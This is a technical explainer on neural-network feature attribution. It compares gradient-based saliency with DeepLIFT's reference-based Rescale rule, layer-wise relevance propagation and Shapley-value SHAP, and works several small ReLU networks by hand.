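# DeepLIFT and SHAP: attributing a neural network's output by comparison with a reference instead of by raw gradients

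## What a gradient measures and what it misses

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a number, called its attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to the output. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and a heatmap of the attributions shows which parts of the picture counted for the label "gazelle" and which counted against it. In a model that scores loan applications, the features might be income and outstanding debt.

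DeepLIFT and SHAP are attribution methods that compare an input with a reference, a second input that stands for the absence of anything notable, such as an all-black image. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) tracks how far each unit of a neural network moves from its value on the reference. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings. A simpler method needs no reference and uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each feature. The gradient takes little computation and is the best choice for some purposes, but the output's reaction to a tiny change in a feature can differ greatly from that feature's contribution.

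### From input to output and back

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. The most common nonlinearity in image networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Other networks use the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, or the similar tanh. Attribution starts after training has fixed the weights and biases.

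Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the main paper on DeepLIFT, draw a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs and one ReLU:

z = 1 − x₁ − x₂,  h = ReLU(z),  y = 1 − h

For x₁ = x₂ = 0.2, the forward pass gives z = 0.6, h = 0.6 and y = 0.4. The backward pass then computes the slope of each step, working from the output to the inputs. The slope of y against h is −1. The slope of h against z is 1 because z is positive; if z were negative, it would be 0. The slope of z against x₁ is −1. The chain rule multiplies the three slopes, (−1) · 1 · (−1) = 1, so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises y by 0.01. In a larger network, many paths lead from an input to the output, and the derivative is the sum, over all paths, of the product of the weights and slopes along each path (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017,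 *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*).

The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) displayed it as an image called a saliency map. The paper starts with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value among the colour channels if the image is in colour. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

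The score is the logit, the number a classifier computes for each class before softmax or sigmoid converts the scores into probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues preferred it to the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona and colleagues have a two-line example of why a large derivative need not mean a large contribution. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

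C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much. Suppose $100,000 is already in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The capital comes to $115,000, of which the first investment supplied $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, though its total is correct.) The second investment ranks first by sensitivity but last by contribution. Both rankings are correct, because sensitivity measures how the output would react to a small change in a feature, while contribution measures how much the feature added compared with its absence.

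With images the two are easier to confuse, because both produce a heatmap. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes the sensitivity question for a car detector, "what makes this image more/less a car?", from the question of what makes the image a car. The answers can be very different. In a photograph of a scooter from *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), the empty street has high sensitivity because painting motorbike-like shapes onto it would raise the scooter score, even though an empty street is not evidence for a scooter.

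Contribution therefore needs something to compare with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an event on a cause are implicitly comparing it with a situation in which the cause was absent, and in a network a reference input has to play that part. (Many papers, theirs included, call it the baseline.) Once there is a reference, the attributions can be held to a budget. If F is the network, x the input and x′ the reference, then

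a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

where aᵢ is the attribution of feature i. This property is completeness. In the investment example the reference is zero dollars in each, and 105,000 + 10,000 accounts for the whole 115,000.

Completeness gives a second reason to work with the logit. Suppose a yes/no classifier outputs the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, and both inputs are 0 in the reference, where the output is 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost 1, and x₁ is credited with the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output is still almost 1, so the two features split the same 0.5 and x₁ is credited with only 0.25, even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by attributing the logit instead.

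The quickest way from sensitivity to something like contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Gradient×input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. In the investment model, this gives exactly the $105,000 and the $10,000. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early preprint on DeepLIFT, explains that in general the product is a first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if the feature went to zero. The method therefore has an implicit reference of all zeros. A feature scores high only if it is present in the input and the network reacts to it.

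The estimate is exact for ReLU networks without biases. Montavon and colleagues show that the gradient×input scores in such a network always add up to the output. Doubling the input doubles every sum inside the network and switches no ReLU on or off, so the output moves along a straight line from zero. Most networks have biases, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. The implicit zero reference can also produce odd results on images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, every pixel of the ball gets a score of 0, so the heatmap never shows the ball.

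### Saturation

When both inputs to the small network are 1, z = −1, the ReLU outputs 0, and y = 1. At the reference x₁ = x₂ = 0, the output is 0. Together, the inputs have raised the output from 0 to 1, but the slope of the ReLU at z = −1 is zero. The chain rule multiplies the other derivatives by this slope, so the gradient is zero for both inputs, and so is gradient×input. The network is saturated, meaning that its output no longer changes with its inputs.

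The table follows the network as both inputs grow together.

| x₁ and x₂ | Output y | Gradient for each input | Gradient×input for each | Fall in y if one input goes to 0 | Fall in y if both go to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, gradient×input splits the output correctly. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the sum of the inputs passes 1 and the ReLU switches off, so both scores drop to zero just as the output reaches its maximum.

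Sigmoid units can also have gradients close to zero. The slope of a sigmoid is 0.25 at its midpoint but below 0.007 when its input is 5. Shrikumar and colleagues note in their 2016 preprint that the gates in the memory units of recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence step by step) commonly use sigmoids and tanh, and that very high or very low inputs to these gates can be highly significant even though the gradient there is close to zero. They also give an example in which a unit's inactivity is informative. A ReLU is active on the reference but off on the actual input, which lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. At the actual input, the gradient with respect to both of the network's input values is zero, so it doesn't reflect this drop. DeepLIFT avoids the problem by using the average slope between the reference and the input, and integrated gradients, a related method, does so by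 averaging gradients along a path between them.

Another way to measure a feature's importance is to remove it, run the network again and see how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus did this with images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering one part at a time to find which parts mattered for the classification. The experiment works if only one input feeds the saturated unit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

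Removing one input at a time fails with two inputs, as the last row of the table shows. At (1, 1) either input is enough to hold the output at 1, so removing just one changes nothing and each gets a score of 0. The output depends entirely on these two inputs, but this shows only when both are removed. The third row is an intermediate case, in which the two single removals account for 0.8 of an output of 1. Something similar seems to happen in real images, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the heatmap changed with the size of the squares, and only the larger ones brought out the main subject. One could also remove features in many different combinations, which is roughly what the Shapley value requires, but this takes more computation.

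### Thresholds and jumps

Saturation can hide a real contribution, but gradient-based scores can also be large for a feature that has barely affected the output. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this second error with a single ReLU with a bias of −10, that is, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output, the gradient and gradient×input are all 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient is 1 and gradient×input is 10.01. Assigning the remaining −10 to the bias makes the scores sum to the output, but the bias is not a feature, so a heatmap shows only the 10.01. Measured from a reference of 0, the contribution of x equals the output, 0.01, and grows smoothly as x increases.

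"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" found the same pattern in a trained network. The network learned to detect which motifs (short patterns to which particular proteins bind), if any, had been inserted into artificial DNA sequences. A better match to a motif should earn a higher score, but the gradient×input scores jumped once the match reached a certain strength and hardly distinguished between matches above it, so weak chance resemblances could receive unduly high scores.

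Jumps in the scores also occur in networks without biases. Montavon and colleagues build a bias-free ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, max(x₁, x₂). At (1, 0.99), gradient×input gives the whole output to x₁ and nothing to x₂. At (0.99, 1), it gives everything to x₂. The output is 1 at both points and the scores sum to it, but changing each input by only 0.01 has reversed the attribution. They also moved a "2" slowly across the input image of a network trained on handwritten digits, and the gradient-based scores swung strongly while the output varied comparatively little.

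### Why gradient maps look noisy

These jumps make the saliency map of a large network noisy. Bright pixels cluster very roughly around the object, but many others are scattered across the background in no visible pattern. Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the derivatives at one pixel. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, even as a share of the largest derivative in the image, although the classifier gave the right label throughout.

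The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path counts only if every ReLU on it is switched on. A small change in the input switches some ReLUs on or off, which adds or removes all the paths through them at once. The output stays continuous because a ReLU's output is zero at the point where it switches, but the gradient jumps. Deeper networks have more of these switches. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues proved in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that in a plain ReLU network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, so it is below 0.001 after ten layers. The gradient of a deep network then looks like white noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the correlation fall much more slowly if the network also normalises its activations.

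That proof covers networks before training. According to the paper that presents it, training should reduce the effect, but training does not remove it. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a well-known trained image classifier. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did.

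Researchers have disagreed about whether the noise means anything. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision or the derivative fluctuates at a scale too small to matter. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-based Explanations*, tested part of this question by training networks that differed only in how sharp the corner in their ReLUs was. They used three image datasets, with ten random starts each. On average, networks with smoother ReLUs had less fine-grained noise in their gradient maps, so the noise comes, at least in large part, from sharp transitions in the function the network has learned. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) instead attributes the noise mainly to taking the gradient, which amplifies high frequencies.

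These two accounts are compatible. A ripple in the function with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 1,000 changes the output by at most 0.001, but it adds between −1 and 1 to the derivative. The ripple is a real part of the function, and differentiation magnifies it a thousandfold. The noise therefore describes the local slope accurately but is a poor guide to what contributed to the output. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model, which seems fair for individual pixels.

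Smilkov and colleagues' own remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over copies of the image with random noise added, typically about 50 of them. The resulting maps are visibly cleaner. Mehrpanah and colleagues object that the average describes a smoothed substitute for the network, and that the cleaner the map is, the less accurately it may describe the network in use.

### What the gradient does well

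The gradient requires no reference, so the user doesn't have to make a choice that can change the whole result. It depends only on the function the network computes, not on how the network is wired. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a full gradient takes less than six times, and typically two to three times, as much computation as the output, however many inputs there are. In the survey's benchmark, a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward pass computed the gradient in about twice the time of the formula itself. Estimating it by changing each variable slightly, one at a time, took almost 29 times as long.

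Saliency maps do carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network trained only on image labels, without boxes. The method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner, which was trained on boxes, failed on 29.9%, but the group's entry from the year before, also trained on boxes, had failed on 50.0%.

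Above all, for questions about small changes the gradient is correct by definition, and the methods that replace it can mislead. A function of one feature is enough to see this:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1)

The output f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls with a slope of −1. With a reference of 0, any complete method must give x the attribution f(x) − f(0). The gradient is −1 at both x = 1.5 and x = 2, so raising x lowers the output at the same rate at both points. The attributions there are +0.5 and 0, which don't show that effect.

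*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, when they are applied to model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks. A user who sees only the attributions cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to a feature near the input. A method is linear in this sense if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem concerns the worst case, but the paper also reports failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. It cites researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that does not hold in general.

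A gradient is guaranteed to describe how the output responds only to small changes in the input. At x = 0.9 in the example, the derivative is +1, which correctly predicts that the output rises when x increases to 0.95. But if x increases to 2, the output falls from 0.9 to 0. For changes of that size, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on the changed inputs.

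## DeepLIFT: activation differences, multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT came out of genomics. Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside, Anna Shcherbina and Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University described it in a 2016 preprint. The human genome has millions of stretches of DNA, roughly 200 to 1,000 letters long, whose motifs help control the activity of genes. A network that makes predictions about these sequences has to detect the motifs, so a score for every letter can show biologists which motifs matter. In one test, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a 200-letter sequence contained both GATA and CAGATG or only one of them. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both motifs, while gradient×input missed GATA.

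The 2017 paper added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Most software implements only the simpler Rescale rule, which was already in the preprint. Genomics researchers still use the method, as tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* on DeepLIFT and SHAP shows, and it has spread to other fields. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the Rescale rule to computer-network traffic, changing only the reference.

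### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Once the user has chosen a reference input, the algorithm has six steps:

1. Run the network on the reference and store the activation of every unit, that is, the number it outputs.
2. Run the network on the actual input and store the activations again.
3. At every unit, subtract the reference activation from the actual one. The result is the unit's difference-from-reference, written Δ.
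4. Take the Δ of the output, F(x) − F(x′), as the amount to divide among the features.
5. Work backwards from the output to the input, computing a number called a multiplier for each unit.
6. Multiply each feature's multiplier by the feature's own Δ. The product is its attribution.

The user doesn't have to choose reference values for the hidden units, because running the network on the reference input produces them. DeepLIFT also never runs the network on inputs between the reference and the actual input. This is convenient for features that take only certain values, such as network protocol codes, because a value halfway between two codes would mean nothing.

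### Contributions, multipliers and the chain rule

Let t be the output to explain, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the units of a layer from which the rest of the network computes t. DeepLIFT assigns each xᵢ a contribution C(xᵢ→t), the part of Δt that it attributes to Δxᵢ. The contributions must add up to the whole difference:

C(x₁→t) + … + C(xₙ→t) = Δt

This property is called completeness, or summation-to-delta in the 2017 paper, and it applies to hidden layers as well as to the input. A user can therefore stop the backward pass early to get the contributions of a hidden layer. According to the documentation for *DeepLIFT*, the Stanford Kundaje Lab's own code, the scores of a higher convolutional layer may be more useful than those of the pixels for some image tasks.

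A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference-from-reference that produced it:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

The multiplier resembles a partial derivative, except that the changes are finite. Its numerator is only the share of Δt attributed to x. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which applies DeepLIFT to concepts inside image networks, defines the multiplier between two units as the later unit's Δ divided by the earlier unit's Δ. That works if the later unit has only one input, but if it has several, the formula attributes the entire change to each of them, and the scores no longer sum to that change.

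Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. If a layer of units yⱼ lies between the xᵢ and t, then

m(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the chain rule for multipliers. It preserves completeness: if the contributions add up from x to each yⱼ and from y to t, they also add up from x to t. The proof only needs the two sums to change places:

```
Σᵢ m(xᵢ→t) · Δxᵢ  =  Σᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t) · Δxᵢ
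                  =  Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) · [ Σᵢ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · Δxᵢ ]
                  =  Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) · Δyⱼ
                  =  Δt
```

The expression in square brackets equals Δyⱼ by completeness from x to yⱼ, and the last line uses completeness from y to t. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to a network of any depth. Completeness for the whole network therefore only requires a rule for each type of layer that is complete by itself.

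The algorithm passes back multipliers instead of contributions because passing back contributions would require dividing by the Δ of every hidden unit along the way, and some of these differences are close to zero. A multiplier, like a slope, stays bounded, and for a ReLU it always lies between 0 and 1.

### The Linear rule and the role of biases

The part of a layer before the nonlinearity computes a weighted sum, y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. On the reference, the same weights and bias give y⁰ = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ⁰. Subtracting one from the other leaves

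Δy = Σᵢ wᵢ · Δxᵢ

The bias b is the same in both passes, so it cancels. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. This is the Linear rule, which covers fully connected and convolutional layers. Biases never receive a score under DeepLIFT, but they still affect the features' scores because they determine how far each unit is from the point where its ReLU switches on.

The cancellation leaves a problem with DNA inputs, because two networks that make identical predictions can give the same letter different contributions. Networks usually receive each letter as four inputs, one each for A, C, G and T. The input for the letter that is present is 1 and the other three are 0. Since exactly one input is 1, adding 4 to all four weights and subtracting 4 from the bias doesn't change the network's predictions, but it does change the multipliers. With weights of 1, 0, 0, 0 and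 a reference of all zeros, an A contributes 1, but with weights of 5, 4, 4, 4 it contributes 5. In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of the four weights from each weight and adjust the bias to compensate. Both sets of weights then become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, and the A contributes 0.75, the amount by which its original weight exceeded the mean.

### The Rescale rule

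A nonlinearity such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh has a single input: y = f(x). Completeness then leaves no choice. The whole of Δy must come from Δx, so

m(x→y) = Δy / Δx

The multiplier is the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point on a graph of f. For a ReLU, it is 1 if the unit is on in both passes and 0 if it is off in both. If the unit is on in only one pass, the multiplier is the share of the distance between the two values of x that lies above zero. For example, if x is −1 on the reference and 3 on the actual input, three quarters of that distance lies above zero, so the multiplier is 0.75.

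When Δx is close to zero, the division becomes unreliable. As the two points move together, the slope of the line between them approaches the derivative of f, so the algorithm uses the derivative instead. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, switches by default when Δx is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰.

When a ReLU receives a weighted sum of several inputs, completeness fixes their total contribution but not how it is divided among them. The Rescale rule applies the same multiplier to every term from the Linear rule, and this builds in the assumption that each input's share is proportional to wᵢΔxᵢ. The RevealCancel rule changes how the total is divided.

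### Three networks worked by hand

The saturated network from the previous section computes z = 1 − x₁ − x₂, h = ReLU(z) and y = 1 − h. On the reference (0, 0), z = 1, h = 1 and y = 0. On the input (1, 1), z = −1, h = 0 and y = 1. The differences are Δz = −2, Δh = −1 and Δy = 1. Going backwards, the multiplier from h to y is −1 by the Linear rule, the multiplier from z to h is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5 by the Rescale rule, and the multiplier from each input to z is −1. Their product is

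(−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5

Each input has a Δ of 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5 instead of the 0 it gets from gradient×input, and together they account for the whole output. (The 2017 paper places the network's zero slope at the step from h to y, but the slope there is −1; the zero belongs to the ReLU.)

As both inputs grow together from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the Rescale rule gives each of them 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The scores rise with the output and then level off, without the sudden drop to zero that gradient×input shows. When the inputs are unequal, the rule splits the change in output in proportion to them. At (3, 1), Δz is −4, the ReLU's multiplier is 0.25, and the attributions are 0.75 and 0.25. Either input alone would have brought the output to 1, so one could equally argue for an even split, which would also satisfy completeness.

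The second example is ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, with a reference of 0. The ReLU's input goes from −10 to 0.1, so its Δ is 10.1, and the output rises from 0 to 0.1. The multiplier is 0.1/10.1, or about 0.0099, and the attribution is 10.1 · 0.0099 = 0.1.

Both of these networks have only one hidden unit. The next one has two, so that x₁ reaches the output by two paths:

| Quantity | Reference (0, 0) | Input (2, 1) | Δ |
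|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| h₁ = ReLU(z₁) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z₂ = 1 − x₁ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h₂ = ReLU(z₂) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 3h₁ − 2h₂ | −2 | 6 | 8 |

The ReLU multipliers are 2/3 for h₁ and 1/2 for h₂. The path from x₁ through h₁ gives 1 · 2/3 · 3 = 2, and the path through h₂ gives (−1) · 1/2 · (−2) = 1. The multiplier of x₁ is their sum, 3, and its attribution is 3 · 2 = 6. The only path from x₂ goes through h₁ and gives a multiplier of 2, so the attribution of x₂ is 2 · 1 = 2. The two attributions add up to 8, the rise in the output.

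Gradient×input gives 6 and 3, whose sum of 9 matches neither the output nor its rise. The 6 for x₁ is right only because two errors happen to cancel. The calculation uses the gradient with h₁ on, as if h₁ had been on all the way from the reference, which adds 2 too much. It also leaves out the 2 that the output gained when h₂ switched off, because h₂ has zero gradient at the input.

Attributions can also be negative. In the 2016 preprint's example of an informative inactive unit, the output falls from 0.5 on the reference to 0.1, and DeepLIFT gives about −0.13 to one input and −0.27 to the other. A negative score means that the input moved the output below its reference value. Kundaje Lab points out that such an input can still be important, since unimportant inputs have scores near zero.

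### Backpropagation with average slopes

The hand calculations follow the same route as ordinary backpropagation. Ancona and colleagues turned this into a general result: the Rescale rule is backpropagation with one substitution. Wherever the chain rule uses the slope f′(z) of a nonlinearity, DeepLIFT uses

g = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

where z⁰ is the value of z on the reference. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, g is the average of f′ between z⁰ and z. The proof compares the parts of the two procedures. The chain rules have the same form, the multiplier of a linear step is its weight, just like its derivative, and only the nonlinearities differ. The resulting multiplier for each feature is a sum over paths through the network, as with the gradient, and multiplying it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the attribution.

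DeepLIFT avoids the saturation problem because the Rescale rule lets a path contribute if each ReLU on it is active at the input or at the reference. A path contributes to the gradient only if every ReLU on it is active at the input.

In pseudocode, for a network of alternating linear layers and nonlinearities:

```
run the network on ref; store z0 and f(z0) at every nonlinearity
run the network on x;   store z  and f(z)  at every nonlinearity

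m = 1 for the target output, 0 for all other outputs
for each layer, from last to first:
    if the layer is linear with weights W:
        m = transpose(W) · m
    if the layer is a nonlinearity f:
        if |z − z0| < 1e-10:  slope = f′(z)
        otherwise:            slope = (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0)
        m = m · slope              (unit by unit)

attributions = m · (x − ref)       (feature by feature)
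check: sum(attributions) ≈ output(x) − output(ref)
```

The Stanford group's original code rebuilds a trained model from DeepLIFT layers, so it can handle only layer types that have a DeepLIFT version. After Ancona and colleagues' result, a programmer could leave the model as it was and override the slope of its nonlinearities. Captum does this by running the input and the reference through the model in a single batch and replacing the slopes during PyTorch's backward pass. On request, it also reports how far the attributions are from summing to the output difference. According to Kundaje Lab, two other programs that override gradients give the same scores as the original Rescale code for the layers in the 2017 paper (linear layers, convolutions and nonlinearities with one input). Operations such as multiplying two activations need their own rules.

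The substitution averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately, whereas integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) prove that the two methods agree within a single layer, and describe the Rescale rule as a layer-wise version of integrated gradients. Across several layers the two methods can differ, because the chain rule does not generally hold for average slopes.

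### Layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT has a close relative in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP also passes scores backwards from layer to layer, but it divides up the output itself instead of its difference from a reference output. In its basic form, a unit with relevance r passes to its i-th input

rᵢ = r · wᵢxᵢ / (b + Σₖ wₖxₖ)

The denominator is the unit's weighted sum, z. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to z to avoid dividing by zero. The sum includes the bias, so the bias absorbs some of the relevance, and the relevance that reaches the inputs may not add up to the output. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) presents DeepLIFT's use of differences as a way to prevent this loss.

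Ancona and colleagues show that LRP is also backpropagation with a different slope, f(z)/z. The table compares the slopes for three units, each with one input x, a weight of 1 and a reference of 0.

| Method | Slope of the nonlinearity | ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1 | tanh(x) at x = 2 | sigmoid(x) at x = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | f′(z) | 1 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| LRP | f(z) / z | 1 | 0.48 | 50.25 |
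| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | 0.0099 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

LRP equals gradient×input if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs and ε is negligible. The ratio f(z)/z then equals the ReLU's derivative, which is 1 when the ReLU is on, because its output equals z, and 0 when it is off. The 2016 preprint proves the same result by following relevance through two layers. Each layer divides by an activation that the layer above multiplied by, so everything cancels except the input, the weights and the final output's relevance.

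LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity passes through the origin, as ReLU and tanh do. The reference activations are then all zero, and the two formulas in the table become identical. A sigmoid breaks the second condition because its value at 0 is 0.5, so the ratio f(z)/z can become very large for small z, even though the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments with sigmoid networks, ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and failed to produce meaningful attributions.

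Koenen and Wright state more broadly that the Rescale rule with a zero reference coincides with both gradient×input and LRP whenever the activations pass through the origin. In the table, however, DeepLIFT differs from both methods when the bias is −10, and from gradient×input when the activation is tanh. All three agree only in ReLU networks without biases.

So in a ReLU network with a zero reference, any difference between DeepLIFT's Rescale scores and gradient×input is due to the biases, and the Rescale rule can't fix gradient×input's problems when there are none. In Montavon and colleagues' bias-free network for the larger of two numbers, both methods give the same scores, which jump from one input to the other. Every ReLU in that network is at its switching point at the reference, so its average slope between the reference and the actual input is either 0 or 1, like its derivative. The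 2017 paper claims only that DeepLIFT avoids discontinuities caused by bias terms, and it introduces RevealCancel for a similar network that computes the smaller of two numbers.

### Which output to explain

DeepLIFT normally explains the logit, because a final sigmoid shrinks the scores when the evidence is strong. Under the Rescale rule, the sigmoid multiplies all of an input's scores by the same number, (σ(z) − σ(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰), where z is the logit and z⁰ is its value on the reference. With z⁰ = 0, this number is about 0.005 when the logit is 100 and about 0.0025 when it is 200. The ranking of the features within one input stays the same, but scores from different inputs are no longer comparable.

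With softmax, the logit has a drawback of its own. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises the logits for cat, dog and horse by 2 each has no effect on the prediction, yet it gets an attribution of 2 for every class. The correction is to subtract the feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

C′(x→c) = C(x→c) − (1/n) · Σₖ C(x→k)

The feature that adds 2 to every class's logit now gets a score of 0 for each class. If another feature contributes 5 to cat, 2 to dog and −1 to horse, the mean is 2, and the corrected scores are 3, 0 and −3. For each class, the corrected scores of all features add up to the change in that class's logit minus the mean change across classes.

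Computing the correction as defined would require the contributions to every class. The 2016 preprint avoids this by taking each unit that feeds into the softmax and subtracting the mean of its weights to the different classes from each of those weights. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a single backward pass then produces the corrected scores.

Because the mean includes every class, a feature shared by two breeds of dog can score highly for both in a classifier with hundreds of classes, since it separates them from all the others. To find out why the network scored one breed higher than the other, one can subtract the contributions to one breed's logit from those to the other's. The 2017 paper uses this subtraction in its experiment on turning one handwritten digit into another.

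Implementations differ in which output they explain. By default, the Stanford code computes scores for the logits, and Koenen and Wright's R package ignores the last activation function. Captum explains whatever the model returns, so if the model ends in a softmax, the user has to remove it to get scores for the logits.

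## Shapley values and what SHAP computes

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) defines a quantity, the SHAP value, separately from the algorithms that estimate it, whereas DeepLIFT's attributions are defined by its backward pass. The name SHAP also covers those algorithms, most of which don't use backpropagation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) lists 24 algorithms for attributions of this kind, 15 of which work with any model because they need only its outputs. The rest are specific to linear models, decision trees or neural networks. Deep SHAP, one of those for neural networks, uses DeepLIFT's backward pass.

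### Coalitions and the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together. Suppose a company's profit depends on which employees come to work. Any set of employees is a coalition, and the value function v gives the profit v(S) of each coalition S. The profit an employee adds on arriving can depend on who is already there, so the employee's Shapley value is the average of that added profit over all possible orders in which the employees could arrive one at a time.

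In feature attribution, the features take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one feature, and 1/3 for the coalition with both of the others.

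We use y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), a hidden unit from the previous section, with input (2, 1) and reference (0, 0). Absent features take their reference values.

| Features present | Input to the network | Output v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (2, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 2 |

If x₁ comes first, it raises the output by 1, and x₂ then adds another 1. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 2. The averages are φ₁ = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and φ₂ = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which sum to the output of 2. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the output in proportion to the inputs, giving 1.33 to x₁ and 0.67 to x₂.

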